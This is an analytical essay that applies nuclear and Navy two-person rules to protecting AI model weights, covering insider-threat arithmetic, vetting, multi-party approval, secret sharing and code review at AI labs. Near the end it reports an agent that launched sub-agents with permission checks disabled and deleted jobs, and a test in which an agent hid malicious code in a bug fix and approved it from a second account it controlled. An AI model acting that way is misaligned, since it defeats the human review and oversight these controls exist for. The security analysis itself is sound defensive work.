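*Two-Person Integrity*, a training text for Navy radiomen, defines it as the measure that prevents single-person access to keying material and to the maintenance manuals for cipher equipment. The Navy achieves this in three ways:

1. Two authorized people are constantly present while anyone handles the material.
2. The containers that store it have two combination locks.
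3. The equipment has two locking devices and a physical barrier.

No one may hold both combinations, or any set of keys that would give one person access to the container or the equipment. No one may have sole possession of the material.

According to Boyd, most safes for cryptographic material had a second safe inside. The command divided everyone into two groups, one that knew the outer combination and one that knew the inner, so a member of each had to be available at all times. When a key was due to change, both people would have to open the safe, take out the card and load it into the machine together, then stay with the card until it was back behind two locks. The same rule applied to expired cards waiting for destruction, so a custodian could no longer copy one in private during that time.

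This rule is weaker in one respect than the one for nuclear weapons, because the training text requires only that two authorized people be present, not that each be able to recognize the other's wrong acts. That may be good enough for paper keys, since anyone can recognize that a colleague is photographing one. It would be much less useful for model weights, because a command that copies a file to the wrong place can look like ordinary maintenance to someone who doesn't know the system.

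The Navy combines two-person integrity with detailed accounting. Under the U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017), items carry a short title, an accounting number and a code that determines how custodians account for them. Custodians carry out page checks to make sure no page of a document is missing, and report any discrepancy. They also reconcile their inventories and report destruction, and the Navy appoints witnesses for this work. Anyone who discovers a violation of two-person integrity must report it. Numbering and page checks reveal a missing card or page, but they have the weakness Heath identified, because they don't reveal that a page has been photographed and left in place.

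Other rules in the same manual do make copying harder. The U.S. Navy bans personal cameras, phones, recorders and laptops from secure telecommunications facilities and key distribution centers. Facilities that generate keys must be no-lone zones, where the people inside must stay within sight of each other. If an uncleared technician comes to repair equipment connected to a protected circuit, the escort has to be technically qualified, presumably to notice if the technician does anything besides the repair. The manual also provides for inspections to detect tampering, bugging and attempts to extract keys from the equipment.

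The Navy also limits how much there is to steal. A private home with a secure terminal may generally hold no more than a seven-day supply of keys. An unattended communications station may hold only the key in current use, inside the machine, and may not keep a record of the lock combinations. If guards would need more than 15 minutes to respond to an alarm there, the station must have equipment that can be erased remotely.

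The unattended station is quite a good analogy for a server that runs an AI model. The secret is loaded and in use, and for most of the day nobody is in the building. The Navy relies on locks, alarms, remote erasure and staff inspections about every 30 days, rather than trying to keep two people beside the machine. Two-person integrity matters when people handle a key, which for weights would mean when somebody loads, moves or copies them.

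### Sealed authentication material

The Navy's key management manual excludes sealed authentication material, such as a Minuteman crew's authenticators. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set the rules for this material in a separate instruction, under the name two-person control. Even requests about disposing of it must go to the authority that controls it, because the Navy's central records office is not allowed to give instructions.

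Two-person control, a rule from nuclear practice, is stricter than two-person integrity because it requires both people to understand the work as well as be present. People often use the two terms interchangeably, as Boyd does when describing ordinary key safes.

The difference reflects what someone could do with each kind of secret. An enemy with a stolen message key can read messages, but someone with stolen authenticators might be able to make a false launch order look real, and a single error could be disastrous. The SL5 Task Force borrowed the name of the weaker rule, "two-person integrity", for AI facilities, so a developer that wants the second person to understand what the first is doing has to require that separately.

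### Electronic and encrypted keys

After Walker's arrest, the NSA promised to speed up the replacement of older cipher machines with the KG-84, which could receive its keys electronically. Walker could copy keys because they came on cards that he could read. Far fewer people have the chance to copy a key that travels from one machine to another without ever appearing on paper.

In the system that the U.S. Navy described in 2017, computers generate, distribute, account for and destroy electronic keys, and operators can send new keys to distant equipment over the air. People still have to control the places where a key is stored or where someone might extract it. The Navy therefore sets two-person integrity requirements for equipment with a key loaded in it, assigns accounting codes to removable media that store electronic keys, and protects the PINs and passwords of the key-management computers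 along with the safe combinations. Electronic distribution thus moves much of the risk from the people who carry key cards to the people who administer the computers.

Encrypting the key itself reduces the risk further. The key is then unreadable without a second key, so letting one person carry it seems fairly safe. That is a good reason to exempt encrypted keys from two-person handling, but the Navy may not exempt them. The Navy does allow some exceptions to two-person integrity, and a developer that wants to cite Navy practice as a reason to let one engineer handle encrypted weights should first check whether encryption is one of them, and on what conditions. Even if it is, anyone who can use the second key can read the first, so the Navy would still need to keep that person from working alone.

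## When the second person is not an independent check

In any two-person control, the second person adds protection only if whatever corrupts or distracts the first is unlikely to affect the second as well.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a company authorizes 10 people to handle model weights, and each has a 1 percent chance of being compromised through bribery, blackmail or a stolen account. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one person is compromised is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.56 percent. The chance of exactly one is 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or 9.14 percent, so the chance of two or more is about 0.4 percent. Requiring two people for access therefore cuts the risk by a factor of more than 20.

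| Chance that | 10 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| at least one person is compromised | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| at least two people are compromised | 0.4% | 8.9% |
| one bad request succeeds, if honest approvers pass half of all requests unread | 5.0% | 24.2% |

With 50 authorized people, the two-person rule leaves the company almost as exposed (8.9 percent) as letting any of 10 people act alone (9.6 percent), so the authorized group should be small.

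The second person also has to examine each request. If honest approvers approve half of all requests without checking them, a lone insider succeeds half the time. For the group of 10, that adds half of 9.1 percent to the original 0.4 percent, for a total of about 5 percent. If the insider can try again after a refusal without arousing suspicion, the risk rises back toward 9.6 percent, which is what it would be without a second person.

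The 1 percent is only an illustration. In an interview with Stanford News (2017), the political scientist Scott Sagan called insider threats "low-probability, high-consequence events", and the rate of such rare events is hard to measure. The second row of the table overstates the risk in one way, since two compromised people might never find each other or might work for rival governments. But it also understates the risk by assuming that each person is compromised independently. If there were also a 1 percent chance of a single event that compromised everybody, such as an attacker taking over the company's login system, the 0.4 percent would become 1.4 percent, with most of the risk coming from that shared cause.

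Bunn (2004) points out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a small guard force may have too few people to apply a two-person rule. Bunn also reports that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. In the 10-person example, requiring a third person would cut the risk to about 0.01 percent, but would not protect against an event that compromised everyone.

### Coercion and inside help

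On the night of December 19, 2004, criminals took over the homes of two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast, entering one by posing as police officers. The bank's vault opened only if two managers worked together, so the gang threatened both men's families and sent the men to work the next day as usual. According to Pedersen, they waited until their colleagues had left at 6 p.m. and then let the robbers in. The gang took £26.5 million over two hours. Prosecutors later charged one of the officials with taking part willingly, and he was acquitted.

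Because of the two-person rule, the gang had to threaten two families instead of one, which evidently did little to hinder them. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a study of major crimes which found that this kind of coercion often works. A third person whom the gang couldn't reach would have been a better defense, much as distant launch centers can block a Minuteman crew.

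The robbery of the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport on November 26, 1983, also depended on threats, but the robbers had inside help. Two guards held the keys to the vault, and each knew part of the combination. Six armed men poured a flammable liquid over both guards, who gave in, and the gang left with three tons of gold. Another employee, who pretended to be a victim during the robbery, had told the gang whom to threaten and had given them a key to the front door and information about the alarm.

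The insider at Brink's-Mat was not one of the two keyholders, so anyone doing the arithmetic above would have counted no compromised keyholders. An AI company should therefore also worry about people who merely know how approvals work, and it probably shouldn't list its weight custodians in the staff directory.

Willing conspiracies happen too. They made up about 10 percent of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. In 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold such material, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

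### Rank and fatigue

People can also fail together because they answer to the same boss. In 1984, after the Indian government's violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, officials suggested that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards serve only on the outer perimeter of her compound. Gandhi refused, saying she could not claim to be secular if she removed people from one community. Her reason was serious but political, and nobody responsible for her security could overrule her. On October 31, two of the bodyguards, one new and one a longstanding favorite, assassinated her. They had conspired, and the crackdown had presumably turned both against her, so the second guard was no check on the first.

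Rank can make a second person a weaker check. Bunn and Sagan report that nuclear guards in both the United States and Russia have patrolled without ammunition, apparently because shift managers wanted to avoid accidental shots. Such an instruction applies to everyone on the shift, so a second guard with an empty gun adds very little protection. An AI company has the same problem if a research director can request a copy of the weights and a member of the director's own team can approve it, so the approver should report to someone other than the director.

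Fatigue also tends to affect everyone on a shift at once, because they share the same workload. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four layers of fences at Y-12, a complex in Tennessee that stores enough weapons-grade uranium for thousands of weapons. They set off several detectors, but a new alarm system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown sick of checking them. The cameras that might have shown what set off the detectors had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard hammering before dawn and assumed it was construction work. An approver who sees mostly harmless requests all day is likely to develop the same habit of assuming that nothing is wrong.

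### Sagan on redundancy

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could increase the risks it was meant to reduce. Engineers add spare components on the assumption that they fail independently, but guards affect one another. Sagan gave three ways extra guards could make a site less secure.

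Adding a component can cause a common-mode failure, which brings down the whole system. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains this with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. Each additional engine makes it less likely that all will stop but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each additional guard might be working for the attackers.

People take less care when they believe others are checking too. If five people each miss an error one time in ten, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 times if their checks are independent, but more often if each relies on the others. Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how relying on several checks failed the US Air Force in 2007, when a plane flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six live nuclear warheads that nobody knew were aboard. Handlers were supposed to check the missiles against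 a schedule, but it was out of date. The ground crew didn't wait for that inspection to finish, and didn't look through the small windows that would have shown whether the warheads were real. The driver called the identification numbers in to a control center, where nobody checked them. The navigator looked only at the wing without the live missiles. After landing, the plane sat unguarded for nine hours.

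People who feel safer overcompensate by taking more risks. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) compares this to drivers who go faster once they have seat belts. A company that trusts its two-person rule might let more teams hold copies of the weights.

A fourth problem, according to Norman, is that the most dedicated workers get around any control that slows them down, for example by propping open a locked door with a wastebasket. This seems especially likely at an AI company, where researchers are under pressure to work fast.

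Bunn replies to Sagan that nobody knows how much these effects matter, because there are no public data on their strength. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Two guards then provide 84 percent protection, compared with 94 percent if they were independent. A third adds nothing, and with six the protection falls to zero. Bunn instead assumes that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current value. Protection then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly. Bunn finds this version more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't think their guards are useless.

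The two models give fairly similar results for a second guard, who helps in both, though less than an independent guard would. Their results differ for a sixth guard. Sagan's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt the value of a fourth or fifth approver than to drop the second.

Ghaffarzadegan tested the three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a guard force. With common-mode failure, security fell as managers hired more guards. Shirking alone only wasted money, though it made the common-mode problem worse. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security, but it left no margin for other failures. The shirking result depends largely on the assumption that a guard's effectiveness never drops below 55 percent of normal. The more useful finding is that hiring stopped reducing security once managers expanded their capacity to supervise guards along with the number of guards. An AI company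 that doubles its custodians without doubling its vetting staff would risk the same loss of security.

Common-mode failure is easier to avoid when controlling access to weights than when posting armed guards. A guard has to carry a gun near the thing being guarded, so each added guard also adds a danger. Airlines faced the same problem after a Germanwings pilot locked a colleague out of the cockpit in 2015 and deliberately crashed the plane. A rule that two people always stay in the cockpit might have prevented this, but critics objected that it created more risks than it removed, presumably because it brings more people within reach of the controls. European regulators later proposed letting each airline decide. With weights, someone can approve a request in software without being able to read the weights themselves, so an extra approver adds little new access if the company keeps those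 permissions separate.

### Making the check more independent

Pairing people at random takes little effort and works well against collusion. In the 10-person example, a compromised employee who can choose an approver succeeds if anyone else in the group is also compromised, which gives the 0.4 percent. If software picks the approver at random, the chance that a single bad request succeeds falls to about 0.05 percent. For 50 people, it falls from 8.9 percent to about 0.2 percent. These figures hold only if honest approvers read what they approve. If they approve half of all requests without reading them, random pairing lowers the 10-person figure only from 5.0 to 4.8 percent, so a company should fix careless approval first.

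Rotating duties reduces collusion more slowly, by breaking up pairs before they become too friendly to report each other. NIST suggests rotation in its discussion of dual authorization, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in their draft SL5 standard. A company should rotate duties within a small group, because adding new people brings back the problem of a large one.

Casinos pair people whose interests differ, just as a safe-deposit box requires both the customer's key and the company's. Pedersen writes that people from separate departments must agree on a count of cash or chips, and that those watching the count often include a cashier and a representative of the state gaming commission. For model weights, the second person could come from the security team, or perhaps from outside the company.

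Unannounced tests can show whether anyone is paying attention. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, nuclear units face frequent inspections without notice, and staff may have to retake their examinations at any hour. An AI company could plant improper requests among the real ones and count how many get approved. If the share approved fell from half to a tenth, the risk in the 10-person example would drop from 5.0 to about 1.3 percent.

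But the tests must not be rigged. At Y-12, the security contractor Wackenhut earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in mock attacks. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general found that for years managers had told guards which buildings the attackers would target, sometimes three weeks ahead. Several participants said defenders had also disabled the sensors that registered simulated hits on them.

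Insiders can also watch the controls. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Moscow, searched for his own name in the bureau's database to see whether he was under investigation. He also avoided jobs that would have required a lie-detector test. Custodians therefore shouldn't be able to see the test schedule or the logs used to monitor them.

### The Personnel Reliability Program

Screening is meant to lower the 1 percent itself. The US military screens people through the Personnel Reliability Program, described in the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015). Officials can later withdraw a person's certification. The criteria go well beyond loyalty. For chemical weapons staff, the department requires emotional and mental stability, trustworthiness, physical competence and adequate training, and a 1987 report that Pedersen cites describes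 the nuclear requirements as the same.

ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025) covers interim certification and recertification. Someone whose background investigation is out of date can get interim certification, with limited duties, if a new investigation has begun and everything else is in order. Someone who has lost certification can regain it if the reason no longer applies and they meet the current standards, but the head of the military department or other component must approve. The Department of the Air Force's version of the manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*, aims to let officials make these decisions more efficiently, which suggests that the process had become a burden.

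It is much less clear how many people the program removes. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*, a report by the audit office of Congress, gives the number of people each service had certified at the end of 2016, but that number doesn't show how many others lost certification, or why. Even a published removal rate would be hard to interpret, since people can presumably lose certification for illness as well as dishonesty, and a rise might only mean that commanders had become stricter. The program therefore provides no measured figure to replace the 1 percent.

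Passing a screening also doesn't mean that someone will stay reliable. Leonid Smirnov had been a trusted employee for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992. Continuous evaluation is supposed to catch such changes, but it depends on colleagues speaking up. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemen later arrested over alleged links to al-Qaeda, worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required them to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none did. In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97 percent had worried supervisors or coworkers beforehand, and their organizations had ignored the signs.

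### What an AI company can copy

The draft SL5 standard comes closest to a reliability program for AI developers. Thiergart and colleagues assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a background form modeled on the US government's form for security clearances. The company checks the answers against sources a private employer may lawfully use.

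| Level | Additional vetting | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | None beyond the basic checks | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks than the levels below | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references | Notice of travel; acceptance of dual authorization |
| SenL-5 (weight custodians) | Interviews with the employee and references | Special custody procedures; restrictions after leaving the company |

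The company would rescreen people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It would monitor custodians most closely and suspend access when warning signs appeared. A developer can do all of this through contracts and company policy. It can also copy interim certification, and the draft allows provisional access during vetting if other controls compensate.

A private company can't copy the government's powers of investigation. It has no access to intelligence files, so it might be unable to learn that a foreign service had approached an applicant. It would probably also face stricter limits than the military on asking about employees' health. NIST's discussion text warns that even using personnel records to look for insiders can raise serious privacy concerns, and recommends involving lawyers. One open question in the draft is whether private vetting can ever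 be enough for SL5. The draft mentions classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information with the government, and new legal authority as alternatives.

Weak vetting makes the choice of the second person more important. The draft requires at least one SenL-5 custodian to take part in any dual authorization for an operation on weights, so the other person may have had lighter screening. This could be a sensible trade if the second person comes from another team and has no access to the weights, because independence may be worth more than extra screening. It would be a poor trade if the second person were the custodian's assistant.

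## Multi-party authorization for access to weights

Multi-party authorization implements the two-person rule in software. The system holds a sensitive request until at least one other person, who can be anywhere, approves it. Software applies the rule every time, whereas the Navy often had to trust that two people had watched a key card go into the shredder. But as with a dual signature on a work order, the approver usually doesn't see the work itself.

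### One request at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a fairly detailed account of such a control. The company argued in a July 2023 post, "Frontier Model Security", that no single person should have persistent access to the systems that matter most for building and running frontier models. Employees should instead ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic compared this to a vault that takes two people with two keys to open.

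By May 2025 the company had automated the process. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes it among the measures for ASL-3, the company's stricter standard for models that might help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. Suppose an engineer needs to examine a damaged checkpoint:

1. The engineer logs in with a physical security key, a small device that proves who is asking. Someone who has stolen only the password can't get past this step.
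2. The engineer writes a justification.
3. A second person authorizes the request at the time the engineer makes it, so last month's approval for a similar job doesn't count.
4. The engineer gets access for a limited period, and the system then withdraws it automatically.

The last step fixes a weakness in the Navy's handling of keys. Walker had up to 72 hours with an expired key card because the Navy relied on him to destroy it. Here the access expires without anyone having to revoke it. However, if the engineer copied the checkpoint before then, the copy would still work.

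Anthropic names three benefits. The security team has fewer routes to monitor, a colleague reviews each use of high privileges, and an attacker who takes over one employee's account is less likely to reach the weights. The document doesn't say how long the access lasts, whether the approver has to come from another team, or how often approvers refuse. It lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the company's next steps, so there were presumably ways around some of the controls.

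### The other nine controls

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten notable controls on weights, and approval by a second employee is one of them. They fall roughly into four groups:

| What the controls check or limit | Controls |
|---|---|
| Who is asking | Hardware security keys; approved devices only; approved network locations only; a fresh login every hour for privileged cloud accounts |
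| What software can run | Only pre-approved programs on employee devices |
| Where data can go | Egress limits; a ban on storing weights outside the company's perimeter; separation between networks |
| Who else knows | Approval by a second employee; central monitoring for unusual activity |

The first group does little against the engineer in the example, who is an employee with an approved laptop. The third group is more useful because it still applies after a colleague has approved access. The engineer can then read the checkpoint, but sending it out of the building should still be slow and conspicuous.

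In February, second-person approval was the only one of the ten controls with a redacted note. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 has the same list with the redaction in the same place. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's next risk report, says that Anthropic again listed ten controls but redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. There is good reason to keep such details from attackers, but outsiders then can't tell whether the approval rule has small or large exceptions.

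One visible exception is a company-wide effort to harden defenses that Anthropic began in early April 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the effort reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access, which can be used without a new request, to systems that contain weights or customer data. The company gives no figures. It could in principle remove standing access from every human account, but a program that serves a model around the clock has to be able to load the weights without waiting for a person to approve it.

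### The insiders outside the scope

Anthropic says its ASL-3 protections cover criminal hackers, corporate spies and what it calls basic or unsophisticated insiders, but not "sophisticated insiders". This is its term for any insider who already has lasting access to the systems that handle weights, or who can request temporary access. Because the definition depends on access rather than skill, the engineer with the damaged checkpoint is a sophisticated insider just by being able to make the request.

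Anthropic's stated protection largely leaves out this group, but a nuclear two-person rule is designed for it. The rule applies to trained and screened technicians who have a good reason to be in the room with the warhead.

The approval control may still stop some of these people, since an engineer who wants to steal weights has to get a request past a colleague. But Anthropic does not claim that its protections as a whole will hold against such an engineer, because that would take more investment in security than it says it has made so far. When it introduced ASL-3 in May 2025, Anthropic promised to keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders, but it still left them out of scope in its August 2026 report, along with nation-state attackers who use novel techniques. The company added that no frontier developer currently meets that bar. This is probably true, and more candid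 than most companies would be, but the central problem of nuclear custody remains unsolved for weights.

People have also argued about who counts as an insider. Claude models run in data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have a commercial interest in AI. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including approval of access for model deployments. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and argues that this has to include teams at those three companies.

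A defender of the policy replied that this threat was out of scope under the May 2025 version, which excludes sophisticated insiders and about ten non-state organizations with the resources of a state. Critics answered that "insider" normally means an employee or at most a contractor, and that the broader reading leaves hundreds of people with both motive and opportunity outside the threat model. They seem to be right about the word's ordinary meaning. Under either reading, an approver at Anthropic has no authority over a cloud company technician with physical access to the server.

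### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed

OpenAI described a similar control in a June 2024 post about securing its research infrastructure. Access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one party, and access to sensitive resources expired after a set time. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had further limited which employees could see sensitive projects, installed fingerprint scanners at some rooms, and begun blocking internet connections that had not been explicitly approved.

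Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out how the company plans to handle dangerous capabilities. In the first version, published in May 2024, one security tier would have prevented people outside the core research team from accessing raw weights on their own, with exceptions for business need. The February 2025 version dropped the tier descriptions and recommended a RAND security level for each dangerous capability. RAND levels are defined by which attackers a developer should be able to withstand, so outsiders can learn less from the newer version about who has to approve what.

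### Approving a request and watching the act

Suppose a colleague approves the engineer's request to examine the damaged checkpoint. The engineer examines it and also copies it to another server. The approver did nothing wrong, because the request was reasonable and the approver never saw the copy command. In a missile maintenance team, the second person would have been present, understood the work, and had a duty to stop an unauthorized step.

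The draft SL5 standard requires two people, one of them a top-tier custodian, to authorize operations on weights, and requires two people to be present in the hardened rooms. Thiergart and colleagues also want dual authorization for operations on the keys that protect weights. They leave open whether software collects the approvals or each person holds part of a cryptographic secret. In the hardened rooms, everyone except top-tier custodians, including vendors and staff one tier below, must have a custodian with them throughout, and the facility logs what they do. Interlocking doors at each entrance stop people from following someone else in.

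Even together, the two rules don't guarantee that anyone watches the operation. Two custodians could sit in the same room at different screens, each assuming the other was doing routine work. A developer that wants something closer to the nuclear rule could have people approve exact commands, monitor what they do, or have two people do the work separately.

Approving exact commands is the simplest of these. The system shows the approver the exact operation, then runs only that operation. The SL5 draft goes further inside weight enclaves, the isolated parts of the network where systems have direct access to weights. It bans interactive coding there and allows programs to run only after they have been tested and cryptographically signed. However, operations that look harmless individually can be combined to steal weights, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware cannot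 prevent such combinations.

The second approach is to log what people do and have a person or an automated system review the logs. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August report, Anthropic aims to log all critical AI development activity and have AI check the logs for worrying behavior by human and AI insiders. This would help with the engineer who copies the checkpoint, provided an alert arrives before the copy leaves.

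Anthropic's monitoring of its own coding agents (AI models that write and run code for employees) gives some idea of how well this might work. In February 2026, a monitoring model caught 91 percent of 187 simulated subtle attacks. In real use, it raised about 10,000 alerts a week. A second model removed common false alarms, software summarized the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The company had not tested how many real problems the second model removed, so 91 percent is probably an upper limit on the share of such attacks that would have reached a person.

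Monitoring also has to cover everyone. The August report describes a case in which Anthropic wasn't logging an employee's use of AI. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone, whereas copying files would have left nothing missing. It believes the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm this without a record.

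In the third approach, both people do the job. Shaya Potter, Steven Bellovin and Jason Nieh presented such a system in 2009 and named it ISE-T, for "I See Everything Twice". Two administrators each carry out the same task, such as installing a mail server, on separate copies of the machine. The software compares the resulting changes and applies them to the real machine only if they are equivalent. If one administrator has added a hidden account, the results differ and the software doesn't apply the changes.

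The researchers built a prototype for Linux and tested it with real users. For many common tasks, it could recognize equivalent results even when people had used different methods. The design keeps the second person from approving without thinking, because there is nothing to approve until that person has done the work, but it also means every job takes twice the labor.

ISE-T would protect weights better against sabotage than against theft. It compares the two engineers' changes, so it should reveal when one of them has altered a model or a security setting. Someone who only reads a file and sends it elsewhere may leave no change to compare. Giving both engineers a working copy of the machine could also make theft easier if the machine contained the weights.

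### Splitting a key among several people

An approval system is software, and its administrator may be able to switch it off. Cryptography offers a stronger version, in which each person who must agree holds part of a secret, so no administrator can bypass them.

Cutting a password in half is a poor way to do this, because each holder then has only half of it left to guess. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published a much better method in 1979. Suppose that any two of three people should be able to recover a secret number. The arithmetic wraps around at 13, much as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so 14 becomes 1. If the secret is 9, the person setting up the scheme picks a random number, say 5, and calculates 9 + 5x for each holder:

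| Holder (x) | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 + 5 = 14 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 + 15 = 24 | 11 |

The shares are points on a line, and the secret is the line's value at x = 0. Holders 1 and 3 can find it together. Their shares differ by 10 over two steps, so the line rises by 5 per step. One step back from holder 1's share gives 1 − 5 = −4, which is 9 when the arithmetic wraps around at 13.

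Holder 2 alone learns nothing about the secret. A share of 6 fits a secret of 0 if the random number was 3, and a secret of 8 if it was 12. Each of the 13 possible secrets fits exactly one random number, so all of them remain equally likely, however much computing power the holder has. For a threshold of three, the scheme uses a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine, and the same method extends to any m of n. Real systems use enormous numbers in place of 13.

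Each share is as large as the secret. Splitting a two-terabyte set of weights among five people this way would produce ten terabytes of shares, so in practice a developer would encrypt the weights and split the short key.

A developer also has to choose the threshold, and it affects whether authorized people can get in as well as whether thieves can. Suppose that each holder is unreachable 10 percent of the time and has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, all independently:

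| Holders needed | Enough are reachable | Enough are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 81% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 1 in 3,400 |
| 3 of 7 | 99.98% | 1 in 29,000 |
| 5 of 7 | 97.4% | 1 in 480 million |

A three-of-seven scheme does better than a two-of-two scheme on both measures. The estimates in the last column are far too optimistic, since a single event could compromise several keyholders at once, but the middle column shows why organizations rarely rely on exactly two.

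With Shamir's method, as with all split knowledge, the whole key exists on some computer once the holders combine their shares, and whoever controls that computer can keep it. A hardware security module avoids this by keeping the key inside a tamper-resistant device and using it only when enough people present their smart cards. The quorum authorizes one use of the key, and nobody gets a copy. This doesn't fully protect weights, because chips can't run a model on encrypted weights in ordinary use, so the module has to release a key to the chips at some point.

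### The internet's root key ceremonies

The best public example of a quorum is the ceremony for the internet's root key. The domain name system translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let computers detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain that leads back to one key, which the nonprofit ICANN has kept since 2010 in hardware security modules at two sites, in Virginia and California.

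Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, and at least three have to take part to activate a module. Seven more people hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and restoring a backup takes five of them. About four times a year, ICANN staff and volunteers meet at one of the sites. They open the safes, take out the smart cards, activate the module and sign the working keys for the coming months. They follow a written script line by line while ICANN streams the event online. The ceremony combines approval with observation, because everyone present knows what should happen next and can object if something else does.

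Most of the serious problems in more than 50 ceremonies have involved physical access. In February 2020 the lock on one of the safes in California failed, and a locksmith had to drill it open, which delayed the ceremony by several days. Two months later the pandemic stopped the volunteers from traveling. They sent ICANN staff the keys to their deposit boxes and followed the ceremony remotely, and the staff signed enough material for nine months in case the next ceremonies couldn't take place. This was sensible, and ICANN did it openly, but for that day the independent holders had handed their part of the quorum to the organization they were supposed to check. A developer should decide in advance what its custodians may do in an emergency, because custodians who can't meet will be under great pressure to give their keys to somebody who can.

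A ceremony suits rare, planned acts. A developer could hold one to create the master key for its weights, restore a backup, or send a model to a new data center for the first time, but it couldn't hold one every time a server restarts.

### Approving the code as well as the person

Most of what reads model weights is software that runs unattended. An insider who can't get a personal request approved might instead add a few lines to one of these programs to make it send out a small part of the weights every night. If nobody else has to approve that change, a two-person rule for personal requests achieves very little.

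Google has published a description of Binary Authorization for Borg, which it uses to control programs' access to sensitive data in general. Before Borg starts a program on Google's servers, it can check that a trusted build system made the program from source code that a second engineer had reviewed. An engineer can override the check in an emergency, but the override leaves a record for others to examine. The engineer who wrote the program and the one who reviewed it have in effect authorized everything the program will read later.

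Anthropic had adopted parts of the same approach by May 2025. For code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, it required extra reviews for some changes, cryptographic signatures that show who made each change, and a designated team to own the most critical parts. In February 2026 Anthropic said that people review code before it enters the shared codebases, and that a Claude model also checks each change for security flaws and for differences between its intended and actual behavior. Automated tests check that certain rules still hold, for example that two machines that shouldn't be able to communicate still can't. These tests are a useful complement to human reviewers, who can get tired. Research code is less consistently part of the shared codebases, although researchers often need the most direct access to weights.

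Review works only if the reviewer pays attention. When Anthropic's coding agent wants to run a command that isn't on a user's approved list, it usually asks the user first. Anthropic found these reviews weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because nearly all the commands people see are harmless. Most users also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

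AI agents can also fake the second person's approval. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise run in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute had given the models internet access and removed their usual safeguards. In one run, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project by hiding it inside a genuine bug fix, then approved the change from a second account it controlled. Anyone can open two accounts on a public site, so an AI developer would be harder to fool if it tied every approval to a known employee with a physical security key. That doesn't address the case where one Claude model writes a change and another reviews it. Even with separate accounts, the two may well share blind spots, so at least one approval for code that can read weights should come from a person who understands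 the code.

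## Permissive action links

The two-person rule limits who can reach a nuclear weapon. A permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock that keeps a weapon from arming, is meant for cases in which the wrong people already have the weapon. With a PAL, an army can keep a bomb in its bunker for years without being able to detonate it until a government on another continent sends the code.

### Weapons on allied airfields

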